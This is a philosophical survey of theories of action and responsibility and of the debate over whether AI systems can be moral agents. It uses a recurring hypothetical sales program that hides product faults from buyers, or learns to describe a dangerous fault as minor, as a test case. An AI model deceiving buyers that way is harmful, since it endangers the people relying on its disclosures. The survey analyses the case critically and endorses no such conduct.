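Bratman made an exception for the design of artificial planners. An engineer can build in whichever strategy works best in the long run, without having to justify each act to the machine. A manufacturer could use this reasoning to build a sales agent that never reconsiders its intention to disclose faults, so that buyers can trust it even when staying silent would obviously be more profitable. Such an agent would keep its commitments more reliably than Bratman thinks a reflective person rationally could, but it would not decide whether they were worth keeping.

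Engineers took up the planning theory quickly. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) described a belief-desire-intention architecture, in which a program represents its beliefs, desires and intentions fairly directly. Many earlier planning programs could replan, but their designers assumed that the world would not change while they did so. In the new design, a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override lets the program reconsider when something important enough comes up.

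### Velleman on the missing agent

Plans are still states inside a person, and Velleman doubted that describing such states could capture what the person does. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he took up the standard theory that grew out of Davidson's work, which says that desires and beliefs cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement. He objected that, on this theory, nobody does anything and the person is merely the place where these events happen.

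*Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks 2004) identifies two kinds of case behind the complaint. One is addiction, where a desire and a belief cause someone to go to a dealer while feeling like a helpless bystander. The other is unconscious motivation. In Velleman's example, he meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's casual remarks provoke sharper and sharper replies from him, and they part in anger. He later realises that he had already resolved, without knowing it, to end the friendship, and that this made his words so hurtful. His attitudes caused his behaviour and made sense of it, but he might fairly say that his resentment was speaking rather than him.

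Frankfurt would look for a second-order volition here, but as Watson had pointed out, people can feel detached from those too. Velleman thought people could also disown their values. He did not want to accept Roderick Chisholm's view that agents cause things in a way that no chain of events could explain. He looked for a motive that does what people ordinarily take the agent to do: review the other motives and add its force to some of them.

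His candidate was the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and also wants the security of staying. If she decides that the reasons for leaving are stronger, her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its force to her wish to leave. She can't step back from this desire as she can from the other two, because asking whether to be moved by it already means looking for reasons.

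On Velleman's unusual account, a reason for an action is roughly something in light of which the action would make sense to the person who does it. *The Guise of a Reason* (Hussain, 2004) gives the example of someone who reaches out to catch a falling glass. "I want to save the glass" and "I could save it by extending my hand" together explain extending the hand, so someone who wants to understand their own behaviour has a motive to extend it. On this version of the theory, the agent's role is played by an aim of self-knowledge, which Velleman called the constitutive aim of action because behaviour without it isn't action at all. In the friendship case, this aim doesn't control the hurtful remarks, because Velleman doesn't realise what he is doing.

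According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replies that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He also thinks addicts take part in what they do, though defectively. This is a good answer to the charge that the standard theory leaves the agent out entirely, but it matters less if Velleman was describing human action at its best, as some of his phrases suggest. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby instead rejects the whole search for an agent among the workings of the mind, because she thinks the agent is the human being in the world.

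Speaks found a weakness in the proposal itself. An agent may be unable to lose the desire to act for some reason or other, but that desire doesn't help it choose between two sets of reasons. A desire to act for the best reasons would help, but people can lose that desire and still be agents.

Hussain doubts that making sense of an action is enough to give a reason for it. A consideration can explain an action without justifying it, so an agent can be aware of an explanation without being aware of a reason. For the fine-sensitive sales agent, "I am mentioning the fault to avoid a fine" makes sense of speaking up, but "I am hiding the fault to make money" would make just as much sense of keeping silent.

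Velleman later tried to bring his theory closer to morality. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' account of *How We Get Along*, he argued that people find it easier to make sense of themselves when others can also understand them, which gives them some reason to prefer openness and shared ways of living. That reason seems real but weak, because a confidence trickster who has to hide his motives from his victims may still understand those motives very well.

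Bratman agreed with Velleman that the standard theory doesn't explain self-government, but he used plans to explain it. A person may have a policy about which desires to count as reasons, such as giving no weight to a wish for revenge. Bratman held that such policies represent where the person stands because they help to organize the person's life over time. The person can still revise them, so Bratman's account doesn't require a motive that nobody can disown.

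### Korsgaard on incentives and principles

Korsgaard gave the most ambitious answer in *Self-Constitution* (2009), which draws on Plato and Kant. On her view, every action involves an incentive and a principle. An incentive, in Kant's sense, is a motivating presentation of an object, which a person perceives or imagines as attractive, frightening or otherwise calling for a response. The principle determines what the person does about it.

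A fine is an incentive in the economist's sense as soon as the government introduces it, because it lowers the payoff of silence. But a salesperson who has never heard of the fine has no Kantian incentive to avoid it. The smell of fresh bread is a Kantian incentive for a hungry passer-by even if the baker hasn't changed the price. Kantian incentives needn't be selfish, since the thought of an injured buyer can be one, and Kant counted respect for the moral law as another.

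In the economic model, an agent's beliefs, preferences and payoffs determine its choice (apart from ties), whereas for Korsgaard a Kantian incentive leaves the choice open. Two nurses may feel the same fear when a fire breaks out, yet one runs while the other stays with the patients. An economist could say that the nurse who stays puts more weight on the patients' safety, and might predict her behaviour very well that way. Korsgaard would say that the nurse has decided what her fear is a reason to do.

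"Maximise your own satisfaction" would itself be a principle in this sense, so it would need a defence. Korsgaard (1999) criticises this principle in *The Myth of Egoism*. A rule requiring people to take the means to their ends does not specify which ends they should have, nor does it require them to give up one satisfaction for a larger total.

Korsgaard holds that animals act too. Kohler (2021) explains that if a Kantian incentive directly caused an animal's movements, the animal wouldn't itself be acting. It also needs a principle, which instinct supplies by making a threat something to flee from or to fight. Human beings are conscious of their Kantian incentives as possible grounds for action, so instinct no longer settles what they do. A person can refuse to treat even grave danger as a reason to run. A person moved by incentives alone would have lost the guidance of instinct without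 replacing it.

Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, uses "normative self-government" for the distinctively human capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. She argues that biologists who find the beginnings of morality in the altruism of apes overlook this capacity because they look at what the animals do for each other and not at the form of the motive.

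### The argument against acting on single impulses

Korsgaard's account is named for its claim that people make themselves into agents by choosing on principle. Garnett (2011) explains this with a political comparison in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, he speaks only for himself. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada has demanded it, because Canada's constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, a movement counts as a person's action when it comes from the person as a whole and not merely from some force inside them.

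Korsgaard derives two requirements from this. An agent must be effective, taking suitable means to its ends. It must also be autonomous, meaning that it is itself the cause of what it does. She identifies the second requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, the rule to act only on principles one could will as universal laws.

She argues for it by imagining someone who acts on one impulse at a time, without deciding anything about similar cases. When this person has two conflicting desires and one wins, nothing makes the outcome their own doing. They couldn't say what distinguishes them from whichever desire is moving them, so they are "a mere heap" of impulses. To be more than that, they must choose by a principle that also covers other relevantly similar cases.

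Garnett objects that a person could identify with a higher-order desire instead of a principle. If Korsgaard answers that people can always step back from such a desire and see it as one more force inside them, the same is true of principles. He also borrows a case from Frankfurt, in which a mother decides that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she can't, and she sides with her desire to keep the child. She needn't think that other mothers should do the same, or even that she would do it again, yet it is hard to believe that she isn't acting.

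Philosophers sympathetic to Kant have also attacked the image of stepping back from one's desires. According to Pendlebury (2025), they object that it makes a person's desires look like alien impulses unrelated to their reason.

Even if Korsgaard's argument works, it doesn't by itself show that an agent must be moral. She distinguishes the categorical imperative from the moral law, which permits only principles that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. A consistent egoist might satisfy the categorical imperative and still break the moral law. Korsgaard tries to rule this out by arguing that reasons are public, so that people who deal with each other must treat each other's reasons as reasons for themselves too. Her argument needs this step, because without it an agent could be fully unified and still indifferent to the buyers it deals with.

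Wrongdoing poses the opposite problem, because if acting well is part of acting, a bad action seems impossible. Korsgaard compares actions to houses. A house has to provide shelter, but one with a leaking roof is still a house, though a poor one. Garnett accepts that this would answer the objection if following the categorical imperative came in degrees. But the argument about single impulses seems to allow no degrees, since a person either chooses on some principle or is a heap of impulses. Korsgaard therefore also needs to claim that some principles unify a person better than others, and Garnett thinks she does too little to show that agency requires this stronger kind of unity.

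### The shmagency objection

Velleman and Korsgaard both hoped to find standards that bind agents simply because they are agents, a strategy called constitutivism. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that this strategy can't work, whatever the standards are. He imagined someone who is told that they must aim to constitute themselves to count as an agent. The person replies that they don't mind being a "shmagent", which is like an agent in most ways but lacks that aim.

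Chess illustrates Enoch's point. Someone who doesn't try to checkmate the opponent is not really playing chess, but people have a reason to aim at checkmate only if they have a reason to play. By the same reasoning, the aims built into agency would bind people only if they had a reason to be agents, and that reason would have to come from something other than those aims.

The most common reply is that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. Korsgaard points out that choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action. Also, someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do, since they want a reason before they decide. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a player a reason to care about winning.

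Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks that both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority, and that this authority doesn't depend on agency being inescapable. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to supply a reason to be an agent. The nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent, just as being a parent may give someone reasons to look after a child even if they had no reason to become one.

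Paakkunainen's reply deals with the demand for a prior reason, but it doesn't show that any particular standard has authority. The objection is harder to dismiss for machines, because human beings don't choose whether to be agents, but a company could decide to build a system that talks and bargains without Korsgaard's constitutive aim. Even a successful constitutivist theory would then imply that the company had not built an agent, but would not by itself give the system a reason to spare the buyer.

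### Fischer and Ravizza on control

Fischer and Ravizza started from responsibility instead of the nature of action. Their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) distinguishes guidance control from regulative control. Suppose a student driver turns right in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have steered it right anyway if she had tried to go left. She has guidance control, because she is the one who steers the car, but she lacks regulative control, because she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza held that moral responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

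An agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a neurologist's stimulation of the brain with electrodes. The test for responsiveness is what the agent would do if the same mechanism operated but the reasons were different.

In their chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza move from weak to moderate responsiveness. A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it would lead the agent to do otherwise because there was good reason to. This condition is too easy to satisfy, since a man who kills passengers on a ferry with a sabre could meet it even if the only thing that would have stopped him was seeing somebody smoking a particular make of pipe. But requiring people always to do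 what they have most reason to do would be too strict, because it would excuse everyone who acts from weakness of will.

Moderate responsiveness has two parts:

- Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. It has to be regular, which means that the agent recognises reasons in a pattern that others can understand, and some of the reasons must be moral.
- Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. It can be weak. The mechanism need only lead the agent to do otherwise in at least one situation where there is enough reason to.

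A human salesperson hides the fault to earn a commission. He can see that the danger to the buyer is a reason to disclose the fault, and that a worse danger would be a stronger reason. He stays silent, but would speak up if the fault were likely to kill someone. He meets both conditions, so he can be responsible for his silence. A sales program that treated a fine of 1,000 as a reason to disclose, but not a fine of 2,000, would fail the first condition because that pattern of reasons makes no sense.

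Fischer and Ravizza defended weak reactivity by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Mele replied with the case of a man so afraid of leaving his house that he misses his daughter's wedding next door and would go out only if the house were on fire. His willingness to leave in a fire shows that he can react to one reason, but it hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that a fire would trigger a different mechanism, such as panic, but they would then need a rule for telling when a mechanism has changed, and they don't give a general one.

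Other critics have attacked receptivity. A person may recognise many moral reasons but be unable to recognise the one that matters on some occasion. The theory seems to hold them responsible for missing it, although blaming them looks unfair. A sales agent could have this problem if it had learned about fire and electric shock in training but was unable to grasp that a fault could cause deafness.

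### Ownership, history and manipulation

A responsive mechanism must also be the agent's own, and Fischer and Ravizza thought this depends on the agent's history. People come to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for it. They must see themselves as the source of the actions it leads to, and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those actions. They must also base this view of themselves appropriately on evidence. Children usually acquire this view as their parents hold them to account and as they notice the effects of their choices.

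This makes the theory historical, so two people who are exactly alike today may differ in responsibility. In Mele's example, Ann and Beth are philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, and Beth has other interests. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth all of Ann's values overnight. The next morning Beth works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. On Frankfurt's view, Beth lacks nothing that responsibility requires. Fischer and Ravizza can say that she has never taken responsibility for the mechanism the brainwashers installed.

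The obvious objection is that the brainwashers could install that attitude too, so that Beth wakes up seeing herself as the source of her new habits and as a fair target for praise. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement about evidence is meant to handle this case, because an implanted belief doesn't rest on evidence in the right way. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what "an appropriate way" means, which they didn't define precisely.

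Critics have also placed the manipulation at the beginning of life. In one of Derk Pereboom's cases, scientists program a man named Plum at birth to grow up to reason selfishly, and he later commits a murder. Mele imagined a goddess who assembles a fertilised egg because she can foresee that the resulting adult, Ernie, will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally, learns from evidence and takes responsibility for how he deliberates, so he seems to satisfy every condition.

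Fischer accepts this result and says Ernie can be responsible. He argues that the goddess's distant intentions make no difference to how Ernie deliberates as an adult. Pereboom concludes that Ernie is not responsible and extends this to everyone, since genes and upbringing would shape an ordinary person just as thoroughly if determinism were true. On either view, having goals supplied by designers is not enough to set a machine apart from human beings. Anyone who wants to excuse only the machine has to find a difference between its engineers and the goddess, or between the goddess and an ordinary childhood.

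Ovenden's *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) discusses a chip that counteracts akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. The case involves no secret interference. The agent acts intentionally, through a process that responds to reasons and for which they have taken responsibility, yet intuitively they don't seem to be guiding what they do. If this is right, an agent can own a reliable mechanism without exercising control themselves.

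### What the sales agent would need

Suppose the harm-sensitive sales agent has told a buyer about the fault. For Bratman, the important evidence would come from what the agent did in the days before. Perhaps it decided on Monday that the buyer must know before signing on Friday, then refused to bring the signing forward and tracked down the buyer's engineer. A program that works out the best message at each turn might send the same warning without any prior intention. The fine-sensitive agent could plan just as carefully as the harm-sensitive one, since Bratman's requirements concern structural rationality and do not restrict a plan's purpose.

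Velleman would ask whether the agent's grasp of its own reasons helped produce the warning. If the agent noticed that it was about to say something it couldn't explain, it should tend to hold back. An agent that sends the warning first and then makes up an explanation would not qualify. The agent that is sensitive to fines could again pass, because wanting to avoid a fine is easy to understand.

For Korsgaard, the danger to the buyer may give the agent an incentive in Kant's sense, but the agent also has to decide that the danger is a reason to speak, and to treat it as one in similar cases. If the thought of injury simply pushed a harm-sensitive agent into speaking, the agent would not meet this requirement, however good its influence on buyers. The fine-sensitive agent may do better than expected, because it could choose the general principle "Disclose a fault whenever the expected fine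 exceeds the gain." But this principle fails Korsgaard's moral law, since buyers could hardly cooperate with sellers who openly acted on it, so she would treat disclosure based on it as a defective action.

Fischer and Ravizza would examine what the same mechanism would do if the reasons changed, for example if the danger were removed. Or a buyer might announce that he plans to use the fault to injure a colleague, which would give the agent a reason to withhold the details. If it recites them anyway, it may be following a rule about listing defects and not recognising reasons at all. The fine-sensitive agent could be responsible if its mechanism regularly recognises moral reasons and would sometimes act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. To be responsible, either agent would also have to regard itself as a fair target of blame because of evidence about its own conduct, and saying so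 because its developers trained it to would not be enough.

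## The debate over artificial moral agents since 2004

Bratman, Velleman, Korsgaard, and Fischer and Ravizza all explain agency by what goes on in an agent's mind, such as its plans or its grasp of reasons. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed deciding whether a program is a moral agent without asking about its mind, an approach they called "mind-less morality". Much of the later debate is about whether they were right to drop the mental requirements.

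### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders took their method from computer science. Every description of a thing includes some of its features and leaves out others. A collector, a mechanic and an economist may all discuss the same car, but the collector talks about its previous owners, the mechanic about its engine and the economist about its resale value. Floridi and Sanders call a chosen set of observable features a level of abstraction. They hold that something is an agent only relative to such a level, and that it must have three properties there:

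- Interactivity: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position in the game, and each bead in a box stands for a possible move. The operator picks a bead at random to choose Menace's move. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made, and if it draws or wins, adds more of those beads. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

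An observer who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose unpredictably but doesn't see it learn, so at that level it isn't an agent. Over a whole tournament, the observer sees its play improve, and at that level it is an agent. If the observer can also look into the boxes, they see the operator following the same fixed rule throughout. At this more detailed level, Menace is no longer adaptive and therefore isn't an agent.

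This apparently has the odd consequence that a manufacturer could stop its sales program from being an agent by publishing the code. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf made a related objection in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), which distinguishes the user's view of a program from the designer's. If a program depends on a table that it can't modify, the designer can see that it differs from a human being. They conclude that such a program isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

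Floridi and Sanders could reply that if the most detailed level always took precedence, perhaps nobody would be an agent, since a neuroscientist who could observe every connection in a brain might find that human learning follows fixed rules too. That is a good reason not to prefer the designer's view automatically. But people who want to know who should answer for an injury have an obvious reason to look at what the designer could see and change.

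### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, looking after a hospital patient. Both take in information about her, make decisions that nobody dictated and revise their procedures as they learn. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is a machine, but the description doesn't reveal which is which, so they conclude that both are moral agents.

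They also suggest a way to measure how good an agent is. People choose a function T of the features x₁, …, xₙ that they can observe, and a tolerance t. The agent is morally good if

T(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ t

at all times, and morally evil if some action takes it over the limit. For an email filter, T could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly.

For a sales agent, T could be the percentage of dangerous faults that it hides from buyers, with a tolerance of 1 per cent. While the fine lasts, the fine-sensitive and harm-sensitive agents both score 0 and are equally good. When the government abolishes the fine, the fine-sensitive agent's score rises to 100 and it becomes evil, although its motives have not changed. A regulator might find this measure useful, but it records only moral performance, and the people who choose T and t make all the moral judgments. *Levels of abstraction and morality*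 criticises the use of such thresholds to characterise moral agents and also identifies problems with the three properties.

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software. They therefore separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for good or evil if it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also has the right mental states. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, even if the dog thinks it is playing a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, so he was the source of these evils but not responsible for them. When a program causes evil, people can modify it, isolate it from other systems or delete it without assigning blame.

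The Oedipus example gives the theory less support than it seems to. Oedipus may not be responsible for these particular acts, but he can be responsible for others, so his case doesn't show that something incapable of responsibility could be a moral agent. The dog is a better example, but most philosophers would say that the dog isn't a moral agent. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects any separation of moral agency from responsibility. She argues that morality is about evaluation, so anyone who identifies a moral agent as the source of an action is already treating it as a fit target of praise or blame.

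### Johnson on borrowed intentions

The philosopher Deborah Johnson defended a more traditional view in 2006. According to Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), she required a moral agent to have beliefs, desires and other mental states that together make up a reason for acting. Those states must cause the agent's body to move, much as in Davidson's causal theory of action, and the movement must have a morally important effect.

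Johnson argued that computers have no mental states of their own. A program may be directed at a goal, but only because its designers built it that way. She added that future computers will still be products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

The point about origins is weak, because a rule that disqualified everything shaped by somebody else would also disqualify people, as Mele's story of the goddess suggests. Johnson thought human behaviour was different because it was non-deterministic, which made it "somewhat mysterious" but also made morality possible. But an engineer can easily add chance to a program. Menace draws its beads at random, and this doesn't make it any more responsible for its moves. Johnson's case therefore depends on her claim that computers lack beliefs and desires.

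Computers can be morally important even if they aren't moral agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, discusses an earlier article in which Johnson and Thomas Powers were willing to call a speed bump a moral agent. Its designers intended it to slow cars, whereas a pothole slows them by accident. Powers and Johnson still held the designers responsible. Brey prefers to call artifacts moral factors, meaning parts of a social and material arrangement that affect how people act and what results. The term draws attention to what a speed bump or a sales program does without implying that it can deliberate. Floridi and Sanders could also use it to make most of their points about software that causes harm.

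### Himma and Véliz on consciousness

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009) starts from the common view among philosophers that moral agents must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. Someone drugged by an attacker into an uncontrollable rage, for example, does not choose freely. According to Himma, knowing right from wrong requires having moral concepts and grasping basic principles, such as that it is normally wrong to harm people intentionally. A moral agent must also see which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in clear cases.

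None of these conditions mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that they all presuppose it. The main reason is that moral agents are accountable, and praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame. Himma doesn't rule out artificial moral agents, because a sufficiently sophisticated machine might be conscious.

This argument is stronger if "moral agent" means a fit target of blame, since such a target must plausibly be able to feel something. Pride and shame seem less important if the term means a competent moral actor. An examiner could test a machine's grasp of principles and relevant facts by giving it unfamiliar cases, without knowing whether it felt anything.

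Véliz argues that competence needs feeling as well. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves identically but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether a zombie that gave to charity or betrayed its friends would be a moral agent, and concludes that it wouldn't. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. Moral agents must be able to govern themselves and answer to others, and both require them to respond to moral reasons.
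2. A consideration is a moral reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it.
3. A being that can't feel pleasure or pain can't care about anything.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain, so they aren't moral agents.

Véliz says that when a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it, the person's difficulty is an instruction for the robot and not a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. If a zombie that has never felt pain moves off somebody's foot when asked, she doubts that it is responding to the reason the person gave. An algorithm may have a list of weighted "values", but in her view it doesn't value any of them.

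She also argues that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. A programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make anyone cry. The algorithm would then refuse to vaccinate children, and after the programmer added an exception for vaccines, it would fail in some other unforeseen case. This is a good objection to handwritten rules, but it is weaker against systems that learn from examples. Her remark that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons is also dated, since language models often change their answers when users argue with them, though this doesn't settle whether they treat the arguments as reasons.

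Véliz's practical worry is that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies that design and use them will escape blame. Her example is algorithms that help expensive, low-quality colleges find poor and vulnerable people to advertise to. The people who chose that purpose should answer for it. This danger is a reason for people to be careful about what they say, but it doesn't show that machines can't be moral agents. A company is still responsible for its sales methods even though its human salespeople are moral agents too.

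### Semler's reply

Semler argues that a robot could have every ability that moral agency requires without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. A moral agent needs information to be available to its memory and reasoning, but Semler thinks this is possible without any feeling.

Semler begins with action, arguing that the beliefs and desires behind it need not involve feeling. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without feeling anything. She can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a longing for it. The main theories define belief by what it represents, the pattern of behaviour it fits or the causal role it plays, and none of these definitions involves feeling. Some theories do tie desire to pleasure, but pleasure at getting something seems to be an effect of the desire and therefore distinct from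 it.

These examples show that people have beliefs and desires that they don't feel. But the people in them are conscious, and some philosophers think that an unfelt belief counts as a belief only because the person could bring it to mind. Semler therefore also has to rely on the theories to show that a being with no experiences could have beliefs.

The next ability is having moral concepts. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compared someone who lacks them to a blind woman who identifies colours with a device and misses the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue calms people, and even find out why, and that it would be too strict to say she had no concept of red. In the same way, a being that had never felt pain could know that people try to avoid it and that causing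 it is usually wrong. Semler still requires more than producing the right words. A being with concepts should be able to recombine them in new thoughts, and one with moral concepts should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention.

Semler next disputes Véliz's view that an agent must feel the pull of moral reasons. People sometimes decide against their feelings, or when their feelings favor both options equally. Suppose a woman is dividing money between two people and changes the shares when she learns that one has stolen from the other. Even if no feeling had influenced her, nobody would conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons. Feelings help people notice suffering quickly, but fear and frustration can also lead them to do wrong. Semler therefore treats feelings as one way to learn what matters in a situation, and thinks a machine could use other ways.

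Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook without understanding it, so Semler considers moral understanding separately. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, people understand why something is wrong if they can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. These abilities don't seem to require feeling. People also understand wrongs they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people who don't know what an octopus's pain is like can see that hurting one is wrong.

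Véliz had anticipated such examples. She agrees that people needn't have felt every kind of pain to understand morality, but thinks they must have felt some. Semler admits that everyone in these examples is conscious, and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative. But Semler still asks Véliz's side to explain why a little experience of pain would help anyone understand morality in general. It isn't obvious, for example, how having had a toothache helps a person see why rigging an election is wrong.

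### Motivation and the zombie

Even an agent with all these abilities might have nothing to motivate it. Semler answers that if moral motivation always came from feelings, people would only ever act to feel better, a view most philosophers reject. A machine without feelings could still want people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a human, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

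The first part of this answer is weak, because Véliz can claim that people must have feelings in order to care about others, without claiming that they help others in order to have those feelings. The second part is better, but it depends on Semler's earlier claim that a being with no experiences could have desires.

Some critics may object that Semler has described something less than a moral agent. Semler replies that such a being could act for moral reasons and answer for its actions, and that critics should say exactly what it lacks. Semler accepts that people who consider emotions central to responsibility will not be convinced. The argument therefore shifts the burden of proof to those who require consciousness, but doesn't prove them wrong.

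In Semler's example, a zombie has harmed somebody, knows that it did wrong, can explain why and offers to pay for the victim's injuries. Semler thinks the zombie is responsible, but Véliz would say that it isn't, because it doesn't know what being hurt is like. More evidence about the zombie's behaviour couldn't settle the disagreement, since they agree about how it behaves. If Semler is right, someone investigating the harm-sensitive sales agent can test its abilities one at a time, but they must also find out whether it feels anything if Véliz is right.

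### Two types of moral agent

In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can do wrong, from responsible moral agents, which can also be responsible for what they do. Semler counts only responsible moral agents as full moral agents. The distinction resembles the one Wolf's JoJo example suggests between having a duty and being a fit target of blame.

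Semler's distinction also resembles Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility, but Semler sets a higher standard for doing wrong. A deontic moral agent must be capable of intentional action, so an email filter that deletes an important message hasn't done wrong just by causing harm. Semler argues that existing AI systems meet neither standard, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence.

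The distinction allows for what philosophers call a responsibility gap. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that the manufacturer of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. Suppose a sales program learns to describe a dangerous fault as a minor one. If the program is a deontic but not a responsible moral agent, it has wronged the buyer, and if its developers could not have foreseen this, there may be nobody to blame. If it isn't a moral agent of either type, the buyer has suffered an injury but the program hasn't wronged them.

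### Companies as a precedent

People already hold some things responsible that have no mind in the ordinary sense, such as companies. The best-known defence of this practice is Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group can hold views that differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should warn a buyer if a fault is dangerous and the buyer doesn't know about it. They then vote:

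| | Is the fault dangerous? | Is the buyer unaware of it? | Should the company warn the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent, even though each director's own answers are consistent. To be consistent while keeping its answers to the first two questions, the company has to warn the buyer, although most of its directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to treat some groups as agents in their own right, and they think such groups can be responsible.

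Some philosophers dispute the precedent even for companies, because they think that only the members act. It is also unclear how far the precedent supports the case for mach ​ine agency. As Semler notes, a company isn't conscious but its members are, so people who think agency requires consciousness can say that the members' consciousness is still necessary. The directors know what an injury feels like and can be ashamed of causing one, while a sales program has no conscious members. The example of the three directors shows that a system can reach a conclusion that most of its parts reject, but not that a system without any conscious parts could understand that conclusion. For this reason, Semler's own argument doesn't rely on group agents.

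### Behdadi and Munthe's proposal

Behdadi and Munthe doubt that everyone in this debate is arguing about the same thing. Some writers treat being responsible as part of being a moral agent, while others think a machine could be one without the other. Many arguments for requiring consciousness concern other abilities, such as rationality or moral competence, which Behdadi and Munthe think a machine could have. They suggest that philosophers stop looking for the conditions of moral agency and ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume it, such as assigning responsibility.

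Behdadi and Munthe partly follow Linda Johansson, who argued in 2010 that people can't observe each other's minds directly and rely on outward signs instead, so a machine that gave all the same signs should get the same treatment. They add the precautionary argument that, in cases of doubt, it is better to treat something as a moral agent when it isn't one than to exclude a real one.

Their proposal faces what they call the demarcation problem. Any test strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some people who should count. For example, a test that required feeling guilt would exclude some adults with psychopathy.

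Véliz finds the proposal unsatisfying. She says people have practical reasons for asking whether machines are moral agents, because if machines aren't, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do. Her worry about companies escaping blame also counts against the precautionary argument, since wrongly counting a machine as a moral agent could leave injured people without anyone to hold to account.

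Behdadi and Munthe's approach works well for some decisions. A legislature can decide who must compensate an injured buyer, or require a human to approve every sale, without a theory of moral agency. The approach works less well for blame, because whether it is fair to blame a sales agent depends partly on whether the agent could have recognised the danger and acted on it. Questions about the agent's abilities therefore still need answers.

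### Is agency a property of an individual?

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency is a property of an individual at all. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology, and on a study of how AI researchers have written about agency since the mid-1990s. On their view, agency is something people attribute to each other and to things, and the attribution can change with the observer and the situation. Some languages show this attribution in their grammar by marking "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use such markers to study whom or what different speakers treat as agents.

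Timaite and Castelle therefore think it makes no sense to say that AI systems have more and more agency, and their argument would count equally against describing a system by an agency profile. They prefer to ask when people give a system a "social license" to act as an agent. Like Véliz, they suspect that companies benefit from calling their products agents because this shifts blame from developers to the software.

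If agency is only a matter of attribution, though, Timaite and Castelle can criticise the consequences when a company persuades everyone that its software is an agent, but they can't say that the public is mistaken. The idea of a licence suggests a more moderate view. The authorities grant driving licences, but only after an examiner has checked that the applicant can drive. Similarly, people may decide whom to hold answerable and still have good reasons to base the decision on what a person or machine can do.

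### When people see moral agency in machines

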